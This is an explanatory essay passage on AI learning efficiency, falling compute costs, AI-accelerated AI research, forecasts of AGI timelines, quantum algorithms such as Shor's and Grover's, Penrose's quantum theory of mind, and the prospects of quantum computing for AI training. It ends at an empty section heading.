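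A system can also be wasteful when it runs, such as by trying 100 approaches where a person would try one. Falling prices offset this fairly quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 for a task a person does for $5 would match the person's price in under two years. The decline is about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but slows to 4.7-fold two years later. At the slower rate, closing the gap would take three years.

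These figures cover only what some model can already do and don't measure how much data a model needs to learn something new. Roodman and Bye also suggest that part of the early fall in prices comes from companies losing the chance to charge a premium, so prices may fall faster than the underlying costs.

### Practice with an answer key

Developers can also generate training examples, which works best when a computer can check them. A model can write a thousand attempted proofs, a proof-checking program can test each one, and the model can train on those that pass. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a correct proof costs $20,000 on average. The failures cost money but do no other harm. Without the checker, someone would have to read a thousand plausible arguments to find the correct one.

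Sutton nevertheless calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed explains that people have to decide which synthetic data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Engineers would have to understand echolocation before they could generate useful training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need their help. When the interviewer mentioned that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulators after comparing them with real roads.

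This objection doesn't apply to mathematics, where a checker can filter out bad data. It is stronger for flying, because no program can certify that a simulated gust of wind is realistic. Sutton adds that no simulator can reproduce what other people are thinking, which matters in many jobs. But human writing provides some of that information, which is a point in favour of the language models he criticises.

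The AI proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence about only some kinds of task. A system can evidently practise on problems with checkable answers and then solve much harder ones, such as the Unique Games Conjecture. That is more generalisation than we would expect from Sutskever's over-practised student.

But the proofs do not contradict Sutton, who had already said in 2025 that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like planning, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions will do in the physical world.

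### Jobs with too little practice

Some jobs give feedback very slowly. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a single score, which it uses to adjust all those steps. If the problem is to launch a product and the results take six months to arrive, a thousand launches in a row would take 500 years. A thousand copies of the model could do them all in six months, but this would require a thousand products that someone was willing to risk.

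People need fewer attempts partly because they can estimate how well they are doing before they finish. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Researchers call this kind of estimate a value function. Sutskever expects better value functions to make AI training more efficient, but says a system could learn the same things more slowly without one. Slower learning is fine for chess, where a computer can play millions of games, but the extra time could rule out learning to launch products.

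Rare events are difficult for people too. American road crashes kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,700 years to cover that distance, so people must learn to avoid fatal crashes from other things, such as warnings and near misses. A fleet of 10,000 self-driving cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive 100 million miles in about ten weeks, and every car could learn from the others' recordings. Pooling experience works well here, but it doesn't help with a type of bank run or reactor fault that has never happened.

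Learning on the job may be a more common problem. Sutskever argues that a human being is not an AGI if the term means someone who can already do everything, because people start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. Patel guesses that a new employee at Sutskever's company takes about six months to become productive.

A language model can learn from the material in its prompt, but the prompt has limited space. If the prompt holds a million tokens and the model reads and writes 50 tokens a second, the prompt would be full in less than six hours. A 2,000-hour working year would produce 360 million tokens, so the model would have to rely on notes, or its developer would have to retrain it on its experience. Notes can leave out something important, and models still do worse on ARC-AGI-3 when they can keep only notes.

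Patel points out that copies of one model could compensate by learning thousands of different jobs at the same time and combining what they learned, which people cannot do. Sutton also expects people to copy experienced agents and let the copies keep learning, instead of training each new agent from scratch. As in the housing offices, this would help most when the jobs have a lot in common.

Retraining may also have narrower effects than developers intend. If a manager tells a new employee not to forward a confidential email, the employee will probably be careful about confidential phone calls as well. If Sutskever is right about how poorly models generalise, a model trained on the email rule is less likely to apply it to phone calls. A developer can add phone calls to its training, but only after realising they are missing.

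### Could inefficient systems discover efficient ones?

Scale might need to make up for inefficient generalisation in only one field, AI research. A system good at AI research could find a better learning algorithm, and a new system could then use that algorithm to learn other jobs with little practice. Parts of AI research also suit an inefficient learner, because a small training run can score each idea within hours.

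Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a limited version of this in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Researchers normally write the rule that determines how an agent adjusts itself after an action, but Oh and colleagues used a second neural network to produce it. They ran many agents in many environments, then adjusted the second network so that its rule would make the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games and also worked well in games that the researchers had not used to develop it. The agents still needed much more practice than people do.

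AI systems have made more surprising discoveries outside AI research, such as the 3SUM algorithm, but Jaffe and Sherburn found that language models doing AI research mostly adjusted or combined known methods. Such changes may be enough for large gains, since Kim and colleagues made training an estimated five times as data-efficient by combining known methods.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5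 to 2.8).

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. But METR found that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress simply follows computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of AI's ability to complete long tasks as proportional to the growth rate of computation, so halving the growth rate of computation would halve that of the ability. METR's result does not refute this model, because METR used a different measure of progress. The result fits better with Sutskever's view that progress now depends on research, although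 he was not describing research done largely with AI.

The estimate is uncertain. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

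Algorithmic progress may reduce the computation a model needs without reducing the data it needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates this progress at about 3.5-fold a year, which roughly means that a given result needs 3.5 times less computation each year. If the need for data fell equally fast, the 270,000-fold data gap between Qwen3 and a child would close in about ten years, or five at twice the pace. Nobody has shown that it falls this fast, and some methods, including Kim's, save data by using more computation.

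An automated search also improves only what its designers measure. Sutskever suspects that companies already take inspiration from benchmarks when they design training tasks, which would explain why models score well but still make basic mistakes at work. A search that rewards benchmark scores could widen this gap. To find a system that learns more like a person, researchers would have to reward learning unfamiliar jobs from little experience, which takes longer to test.

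### When do forecasters expect broad automation?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey conducted that April and May. Respondents included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition limits how inefficiently the system can run, but not how inefficiently it can be trained.

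The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These overall chances are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

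The same panel seems to have underestimated progress in software. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But developers can train models on many software tasks whose results can be checked automatically, so fast progress in software is weaker evidence about occupations where such tasks are scarce.

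An AI system may perform far better in some fields than in others. It could make a major discovery by succeeding once in its best field, after as many failures as its developer can afford. But to automate nearly all office work, it would also have to succeed in occupations where it is weak, where examples may be scarce and mistakes expensive. The less efficiently AI systems learn, the more time we should expect between these two milestones.

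## Which problems can quantum computers speed up, and does intelligence depend on them?

If more computing power can make up for inefficient learning, a much more powerful kind of computer might make up for a great deal of it. Quantum computers should be far faster than ordinary (classical) computers at a few tasks, but for most tasks nobody knows of a large advantage. The popular explanation that they try every answer at once is misleading, and understanding why helps to explain which problems they can speed up.

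### Answers that cancel out

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two. Physicists describe the superposition with two numbers, called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit produces either 0 or 1 and ends the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude.

Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out, an effect called interference. For example, one standard operation turns 0 into a superposition in which both amplitudes are 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same superposition, except that the amplitude of 1 is −1/√2. If a qubit starts as 0 and we measure it after one operation, we get 0 or 1 with equal odds, as with a tossed coin. If we instead apply the operation twice before measuring, the amplitude of 1 is ½ − ½ = 0 and the amplitude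 of 0 is ½ + ½ = 1, so we always get 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time would still give equal odds.

A system of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. For 300 qubits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n qubits. So 300 qubits can store about 37 characters of text, the same as 300 ordinary bits.

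A quantum computer could put every possible key to a cipher into an equal superposition and test them all in one step, but measuring the result would reveal only one random key and whether it works. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) points out that with 2ⁿ candidates this succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as one classical guess. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

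### Finding a hidden period

Peter Shor discovered in 1994 how to do this for factoring. His method relies on a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for instance, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat. The period is 6, so 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It also equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3, so the factors are 7 and 3. If the period is unhelpful, one can start again with the powers of another number.

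For a number with 600 digits, the period may itself have hundreds of digits, so a classical computer cannot find it by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and computes all their remainders together. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the period. Without this step, a measurement would give only one random remainder. The algorithm takes polynomial time, so a large quantum computer could break the RSA cipher, which Kearns and Valiant used in their hardness proof.

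### Searching without a pattern

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum search method that needs no period or other pattern. Suppose one of four closed boxes contains a prize. The search starts with an equal superposition of the boxes, and a query reverses the sign of the amplitude for the box with the prize. The next operation reflects each amplitude about the average, so an amplitude above the average ends up the same distance below it.

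| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 (prize) | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the query | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| After reflection about the average, ¼ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measuring now finds the prize with certainty after one query, whereas opening one box finds it a quarter of the time. With a million boxes, the prize's amplitude starts at 0.001 and initially grows by about 0.002 per round, so the search takes about 785 queries. Opening boxes one at a time would take about 500,000 on average. In general, Grover's search needs about √N queries for N candidates.

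Grover's method therefore reduces a brute-force search through 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to about 2⁵⁰ queries. At a billion queries a second, the search would take 13 days instead of 40 trillion years, although quantum hardware is much slower than this. The method doubles the number of yes/no choices that brute force can handle, whereas a machine a thousand times faster adds only ten. But the work still grows exponentially, and searching 2²⁰⁰ candidates would take about 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

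Grover's search isn't fast enough to make the idealised learners practical. Using it to find the best of AIXItl's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than a universe full of computers could have completed since the Big Bang. Good heuristics can save far more. Rintanen's planner took seconds on a satellite problem for which Grover's search would need a number of queries with about three million digits.

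Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can search closed boxes much faster than Grover's. We can see why by comparing a search of boxes that are all empty with a search in which one box contains a prize. A query can make the two searches differ only through the amplitude on the prize's box. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1, and the prize could be in any of the N boxes, so the typical amplitude on its box is about 1/√N. Each query can therefore make the two searches differ by only about 2/√N, and it takes about √N queries before a measurement can reliably tell them apart.

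With a small number of queries k, a quantum search has about a 4k²/N chance of success, compared with k/N for a classical search. With a trillion boxes and 1,000 queries, the quantum search's chance is one in 250,000 instead of one in a billion.

### BQP and NP-hard problems

BQP is the class of yes/no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer reduces that chance, to less than one in a thousand with 101 runs. BQP contains everything in P, along with problems such as factoring that have no known fast classical method.

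Most theorists think BQP contains no NP-hard problems. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because BQP contains P. Bennett and colleagues stress that their theorem does not settle the question. It concerns boxes whose contents are hidden until a query, whereas the clues of a Sudoku are all visible, and a quantum algorithm might be able to use them. But the theorem does show that quantum mechanics alone isn't enough, so a fast algorithm would have to exploit the problem's structure.

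Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that quantum researchers have tried for decades to solve NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, efficiently, without success. Such evidence can mislead, as it did for 3SUM, but if theorists are right that quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, then quantum computers have the same limit as people.

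### Do large speedups need structure?

Periodic inputs are rare. Only one in 10²⁹⁸ strings of 1,000 bits consists of a ten-bit block repeated 100 times. Scott Aaronson has suggested a "law of conservation of weirdness". *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tendency of superpolynomial quantum speedups to appear only where an algorithm can exploit some global structure. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would make part of this idea precise, and *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proved it in November 2026. A research system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

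The theorem applies mainly to queries, or reads of the input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on a superposition of boxes. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries and then outputs yes or no. Its amplitudes are polynomials in the hidden bits, and each query raises their degree by at most one, so their final degree is at most T. The probability of a yes is found by squaring amplitudes, so it is a polynomial p of degree at most 2T.

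The influence of box i measures how much p changes when someone changes that box's bit:

Infᵢ[p] = the average of (p(X) − p(Xⁱ))² over all inputs X,

where Xⁱ is X with bit i changed. Turturean proved that if p has degree at most d, always lies between 0 and 1, and has a variance of at least ε across all inputs, then at least one box has an influence of (ε/d)⁷ or more.

The condition on variance is necessary. Suppose an algorithm outputs yes with a probability equal to the fraction of boxes that contain a 1. With a million boxes, no single box has much influence. But if the bits are random, the fraction is nearly always within 0.2 percentage points of one half, so a classical computer can estimate the probability as 50% without opening any boxes.

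A classical computer can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm on most inputs as follows.

1. If p hardly varies across the possible contents of the unopened boxes, give its average as the answer.
2. Otherwise, open the box with the greatest influence.
3. Put its bit into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in the remaining boxes, and return to step 1.

The total influence of all the boxes is at most 2T, which limits how long this can go on. To estimate the quantum algorithm's probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the classical computer needs at most (4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ × δ⁸) queries. This is polynomial but enormous, about 6.6 × 10³⁴ for ten quantum queries with ε and δ both 0.1. If the input has fewer boxes than that, opening all of them takes fewer queries. The formula is only an upper limit, so the true number may be much lower.

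The proof gives each input a set of weights, one for each box, called a fractional certificate. Changing p by some amount requires changing boxes whose weights add up to at least that amount. Earlier researchers had shown that the weights at each input need to add up to only about d². If they were always spread thinly over many boxes, changing p noticeably would require changing many boxes, and nearly all random inputs would give similar values of p. So if p varies a lot, some box should have a large influence. Different inputs can have different weights, which makes this difficult to prove, but Turturean's proof overcomes the difficulty.

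For yes/no questions, a superpolynomial saving in queries requires structure, such as a guarantee that the input belongs to a tiny, special set. This does not hold for every kind of problem. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry in which the boxes contain random bits, yet a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer to find a valid answer.

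The theorem also does not limit savings in total running time. A computer can read a 2,048-bit number in 2,048 queries, and all the difficulty of factoring it is in the calculation that follows. Step 1 of the classical imitation may also take an enormous amount of calculation, even when it opens no boxes.

The theorem concerns inputs made of random bits. Photographs and sentences are not random, so it does not rule out a large quantum speedup for learning from them. Such a speedup would have to exploit their structure. Ordinary learning also depends on structure, such as functions built from small parts, but nobody has shown that this kind of structure makes wrong answers cancel the way a hidden period does.

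Theorists had hoped to show that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones by giving both access to the same boxes of random bits. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) also shows that, if the conjecture holds, proving a quantum advantage on typical problems of this kind would prove that no polynomial-time method can count the solutions of a logical formula. Whether such a method exists is a major open problem.

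### Could a quantum computer do what no ordinary computer can?

Some enthusiasts have hoped for hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

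A quantum computer can't solve it either, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one by tracking its amplitudes. There are about 10¹⁵ amplitudes for 50 qubits, and every extra qubit doubles the total. The simulation soon becomes impractical but remains possible in principle. Schemes for hypercomputation usually require something infinite, such as an infinitely precise measurement, which is probably impossible.

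One argument is that quantum computers therefore cannot contribute to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its premises are that superintelligence depends on ever more computing power, that classical computers have limited power, that quantum computers face the same limit on what is computable, and that they probably can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

The argument's premises are mostly reasonable, but they don't show that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence. Speed matters even when the set of computable functions stays the same. A modern data centre can compute nothing that a 1950s computer couldn't with enough time and memory, so by the same reasoning it couldn't contribute to superintelligence either. A speedup can also be useful without extending to NP-hard problems. The argument would work only if superintelligence required hypercomputation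 or fast solutions to NP-hard problems, and nobody has shown either. Whether known quantum speedups would make AI training cheaper is a separate question.

A better reason to doubt that AGI needs a quantum computer is that the known strengths of quantum computers are unlike ours. Factoring large numbers is one of them, and people are terrible at it. If the brain were a quantum computer in the usual sense, we might expect it to be good at something that quantum computers do well and classical ones do badly.

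*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) offers little support for a link between quantum computing and superintelligence, though some writers cite it as an early source for the idea. In a note, Bostrom says quantum computing "maybe" deserves consideration in the longer term. His forecast relies on ordinary chips, and he assumes that quantum effects play no functional role in high-level thinking.

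The forum thread *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* likewise reports hearing the claim only from interested amateurs. It offers brain emulation as the best case for the claim, because accurately modelling quantum chemistry takes work that grows exponentially with the number of atoms, but says approximations would probably be good enough. An AGI also doesn't have to copy the brain atom by atom.

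### Penrose's argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has a more ambitious argument, based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that can express basic arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose says that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, which they could not do if their reasoning followed such a set of rules. He concludes that human understanding isn't an algorithm.

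The usual objection is that the Gödel statement is true only if the rules are consistent. People can see that if the rules are consistent, then the statement is true, but a computer following the rules can prove that too. To know that the statement itself is true, a mathematician would have to know that the rules behind human reasoning are consistent. Nobody has written those rules down, and people make mistakes, so we can't be sure the rules are consistent.

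AI progress has also made Penrose's conclusion less plausible. If original mathematics depended on something no algorithm could do, we would expect AI systems on classical chips to be bad at it, but they have proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. Penrose could reply that these systems don't understand their proofs, but matching human performance doesn't require understanding in his sense.

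Even if Penrose were right, a quantum computer would not be enough, because a classical algorithm can simulate it. His theory needs new physics that no algorithm can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff call this theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It concerns microtubules, which are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. Penrose and Hameroff propose that many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition of slightly different shapes, that gravity eventually causes this superposition to collapse, and that each collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

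The time before collapse is t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed shapes. More tubulin means more energy and a faster collapse. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), the theory originally required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins to stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds, and since 2014 it has also allowed for about 10¹⁵ tubulins for a ten-millionth of a second.

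### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

A superposition normally disappears when its surroundings pick up information about it, a process called decoherence. Designers of quantum computers limit decoherence with shielding and often extreme cold, whereas the brain is warm and wet. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculated how long superpositions could survive in the brain.

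When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions in two places at once, about ten nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule would destroy an ion's superposition over that distance. Tegmark estimated that superpositions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule before decoherence destroyed them. The brain processes relevant to thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times as long.

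In reply, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, accept that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, but say that Orch OR doesn't use them. They also say that Tegmark's microtubule calculation is about a different theory, in which a wave travelling along the tube is in two places at once. Tegmark assumed a separation of at least 24 nanometres, the width of the tube, whereas Orch OR requires atomic nuclei to be separated by only about their own width, some ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They think this could rise to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water around the microtubules provides extra protection.

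They are right that Tegmark's figure for microtubules doesn't apply directly to Orch OR. But their own figure without the extra protection is still at least ten times too short for the brain processes that Tegmark considered. They also get the longer times mainly by making the superposition much smaller. Atoms in a warm protein jiggle over distances tens of thousands of times the width of a nucleus, so it is hard to see how such a tiny difference could affect a neuron.

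Quantum effects seem to play a part in some biological processes, perhaps including birds' magnetic sense, but this is different from computing with large, long-lasting superpositions. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, describes the idea that the brain is a quantum computer as the weakest case in the field, because of decoherence.

### Experiments on microtubules

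Recent experiments have tested whether anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules, as Orch OR predicts. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane.

However, all the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats may have become used to the anaesthetic. Four other rats never received the drug, and over many sessions they also slowed by 69 seconds. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group, but a control group on the same schedule would have been more convincing.

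*Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory, cites a study in mice as dramatic confirmation of the result. Ma and Wang agree that the study broadly supports it, but call for larger studies by independent laboratories, with the analysis planned in advance.

Even a clear effect would not show that quantum states are involved. Microtubules transport materials within neurons and influence their firing, so a drug that changes them could alter the response to anaesthesia through classical processes alone.

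Other experiments look for quantum effects more directly, mostly in microtubules outside the body. When researchers shine ultraviolet light on a microtubule, the absorbed energy travels along it for a short distance. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics reduced this distance from 6.6 nanometres to between 5.6 and 5.8. Ma and Wang think quantum effects explain the energy's movement better than a purely classical account does. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one of the eight-nanometre tubulin units that make up the tube, and a quantum state shared by billions of these units would extend much further.

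Wiest (2025) is more favourable in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. Wiest, who co-authored the rat study, also cites signals from living human brains as direct evidence of large-scale entanglement, in which the quantum states of many particles are linked. Ma and Wang conclude that most evidence for quantum effects in microtubules comes from outside the body, and that its relevance to a living brain remains uncertain.

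In October 2026 *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still argued for measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly. It proposes testing whether anaesthetics weaken the collective glow of microtubules under ultraviolet light, and whether stronger doses weaken it more. A positive result would strengthen the evidence for a link between anaesthesia and microtubules. But Ma and Wang put the lifetime of the quantum state seen in such experiments at about 10⁻⁸ seconds, 100,000 times shorter than the fastest brain process in Tegmark's comparison. To show that the brain computes with these states, researchers would also have to explain how the results could reach the neurons before the states disappear.

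## Would quantum computers make AI training much cheaper?

Quantum computers probably won't make AI training much cheaper in the next decade or two. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion from a survey of quantum algorithms that might help to train neural networks. Several take fewer steps than classical algorithms, including one for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, but each step takes much longer on a quantum computer.

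### What a dollar buys

Gundlach and colleagues compare how many operations one dollar buys in one second. For quantum computers, they start from superconducting processors that rent for about $1.60 a second and run about two million steps a second. Qubits make frequent errors, so a reliable machine must combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit, an error-corrected unit of quantum information. Gundlach and colleagues assume this error correction makes the machine 100 times slower. A dollar then buys about 10⁴ operations, or 10⁵ if the machine works on several qubits at once.

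An Nvidia H100 chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour. At $3 an hour, a dollar rents 1,200 of them for one second, enough for about 10¹⁸ operations. The quantum computer is therefore at a disadvantage by a factor of about 10¹³, or ten trillion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of roughly 10³ to slower operations, 10² to error correction and 10⁸ to the parallel work that AI chips do for the same money.

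This is a rough figure. The rented processors have too few qubits for useful error correction, so the price of a working machine is a guess. The comparison also treats one quantum gate (an elementary operation on one or a few qubits) as equal to one multiplication of 16-bit numbers. A quantum computer would need a hundred gates or more for that multiplication, so this simplification favours the quantum computer.

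### How large would a problem have to be?

An algorithm with fewer but more expensive steps is still cheaper overall if the problem is large enough. To search N candidates, Grover's algorithm needs about √N queries, while a classical search needs about N. If each quantum step costs S times as much as a classical one, the two methods break even at N = S². With S at 10¹³, that is 10²⁶ candidates. If S fell a thousandfold, to 10¹⁰, the break-even point would fall a millionfold, to 10²⁰.

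The same calculation works for other tasks, leaving out constant factors:

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even N if S = 10¹³ | Break-even N if S = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search N candidates | N | √N | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ |
| Multiply two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Attention over N tokens | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ |
| Cluster N items | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

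The matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model have about 16,000 rows, far fewer than the break-even size of 10¹³. Multiplying two matrices of that size would take a classical computer 10³⁹ steps, two trillion times as many as Grok 4's training run. Even after a thousandfold improvement, the break-even multiplication would take 2,000 times as many steps as that run. The quantum method also gives only approximate answers, and halving the error doubles the work.

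Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others. The quantum method for computing attention assumes that only a few other tokens matter to each token. It would break even with classical computing at 10²⁶ tokens, which is hundreds of billions of times the amount of public text people have written.

Developers also search for good training settings, such as how quickly to adjust the network. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of involved several hundred experiments. Using a model that includes hardware trends, they forecast that a quantum computer would break even at 10²⁴ experiments. For 500 experiments, Grover's search would need about 20 runs, a 25-fold reduction that is far too small to offset the quantum computer's ten-trillion-fold disadvantage. The quantum computer would also have to carry out the training itself and get the same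 result every time, because Grover's search easily fails when the answers are noisy.

Clustering looks more promising. Developers use it to group similar items in their training data so that they can remove duplicates and choose useful examples. The quantum saving is exponential, and the break-even point is only about 14 times the number of tokens in Qwen3's training data. A thousandfold improvement would bring that point well within reach. But the method works only if the data fall into clear clusters and the quantum computer can load the data quickly.

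Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions, for instance by multiplying running times by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. Matrix multiplication almost always broke even after 2050 or not at all. More favourable assumptions hardly helped Grover's search, because each calculation in the model must also finish within a month. Grover's queries have to run one after another, and at 20,000 a second, the 10¹³ queries needed at today's break-even point would take 16 years.

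### Getting the data in

Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, so in principle they can encode a trillion numbers. But if the numbers arrive one at a time, setting the amplitudes takes about a trillion operations, and a classical computer could process the numbers in that time.

Quantum random-access memory (QRAM) would remove this delay. Given a superposition of addresses, it would return a superposition of the items stored there. In the leading design, the bucket brigade, switches form a branching tree with the data at the tips. A request for one item among a trillion passes through only about 40 levels of switches, which keeps errors down. But the device needs about a trillion switches that can hold quantum states, and correcting errors in all of them would take about a trillion operations per request.

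Some machine-learning algorithms make so few requests to QRAM that they could use it without error correction. Grover's search through a trillion items would make nearly a million requests, so without error correction the QRAM's switches would have to be far more reliable than today's quantum gates, which fail once in every 100 to 1,000 operations. In a panel discussion published as *Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025), the physicist Aram Harrow said there are good arguments that QRAM is unrealistic.

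### Getting the answer out

Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented the HHL algorithm, on which many proposals for quantum machine learning depend. It solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known numbers, b is a list of n known numbers and x is a list of n unknowns. Many statistical methods reduce to such equations. The number of steps needed depends on n, on the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A, called s, and on the condition number, κ, which measures how much the equation can magnify small errors. A good classical method takes about n × s × κ steps, and HHL takes about log n × s × κ, leaving out smaller factors. With a billion unknowns, HHL replaces a factor of a billion with one of about 30.

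To keep this exponential advantage, a problem has to meet several conditions:

- The computer can load b quickly.
- Both s and κ grow no faster than a power of log n.
- The user needs only a summary of x, such as a weighted average. HHL produces x as a quantum state, and reading out all n numbers takes at least about n steps.
- A is not "low-rank", which roughly means that a few underlying factors do not explain most of it. If they do, a classical computer can take a similar shortcut.

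The third condition is a problem for AI training because the result of training is a list of billions of numbers, and the developer needs all of them. In 2021, Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues found a way round this for very wide neural networks, using an algorithm that gives the trained network's answer to a question without producing the network. The other conditions held for a standard collection of handwritten digits, but every answer would require a quantum computer with QRAM. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the method extends to most machine-learning problems.

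### Speedups that disappeared

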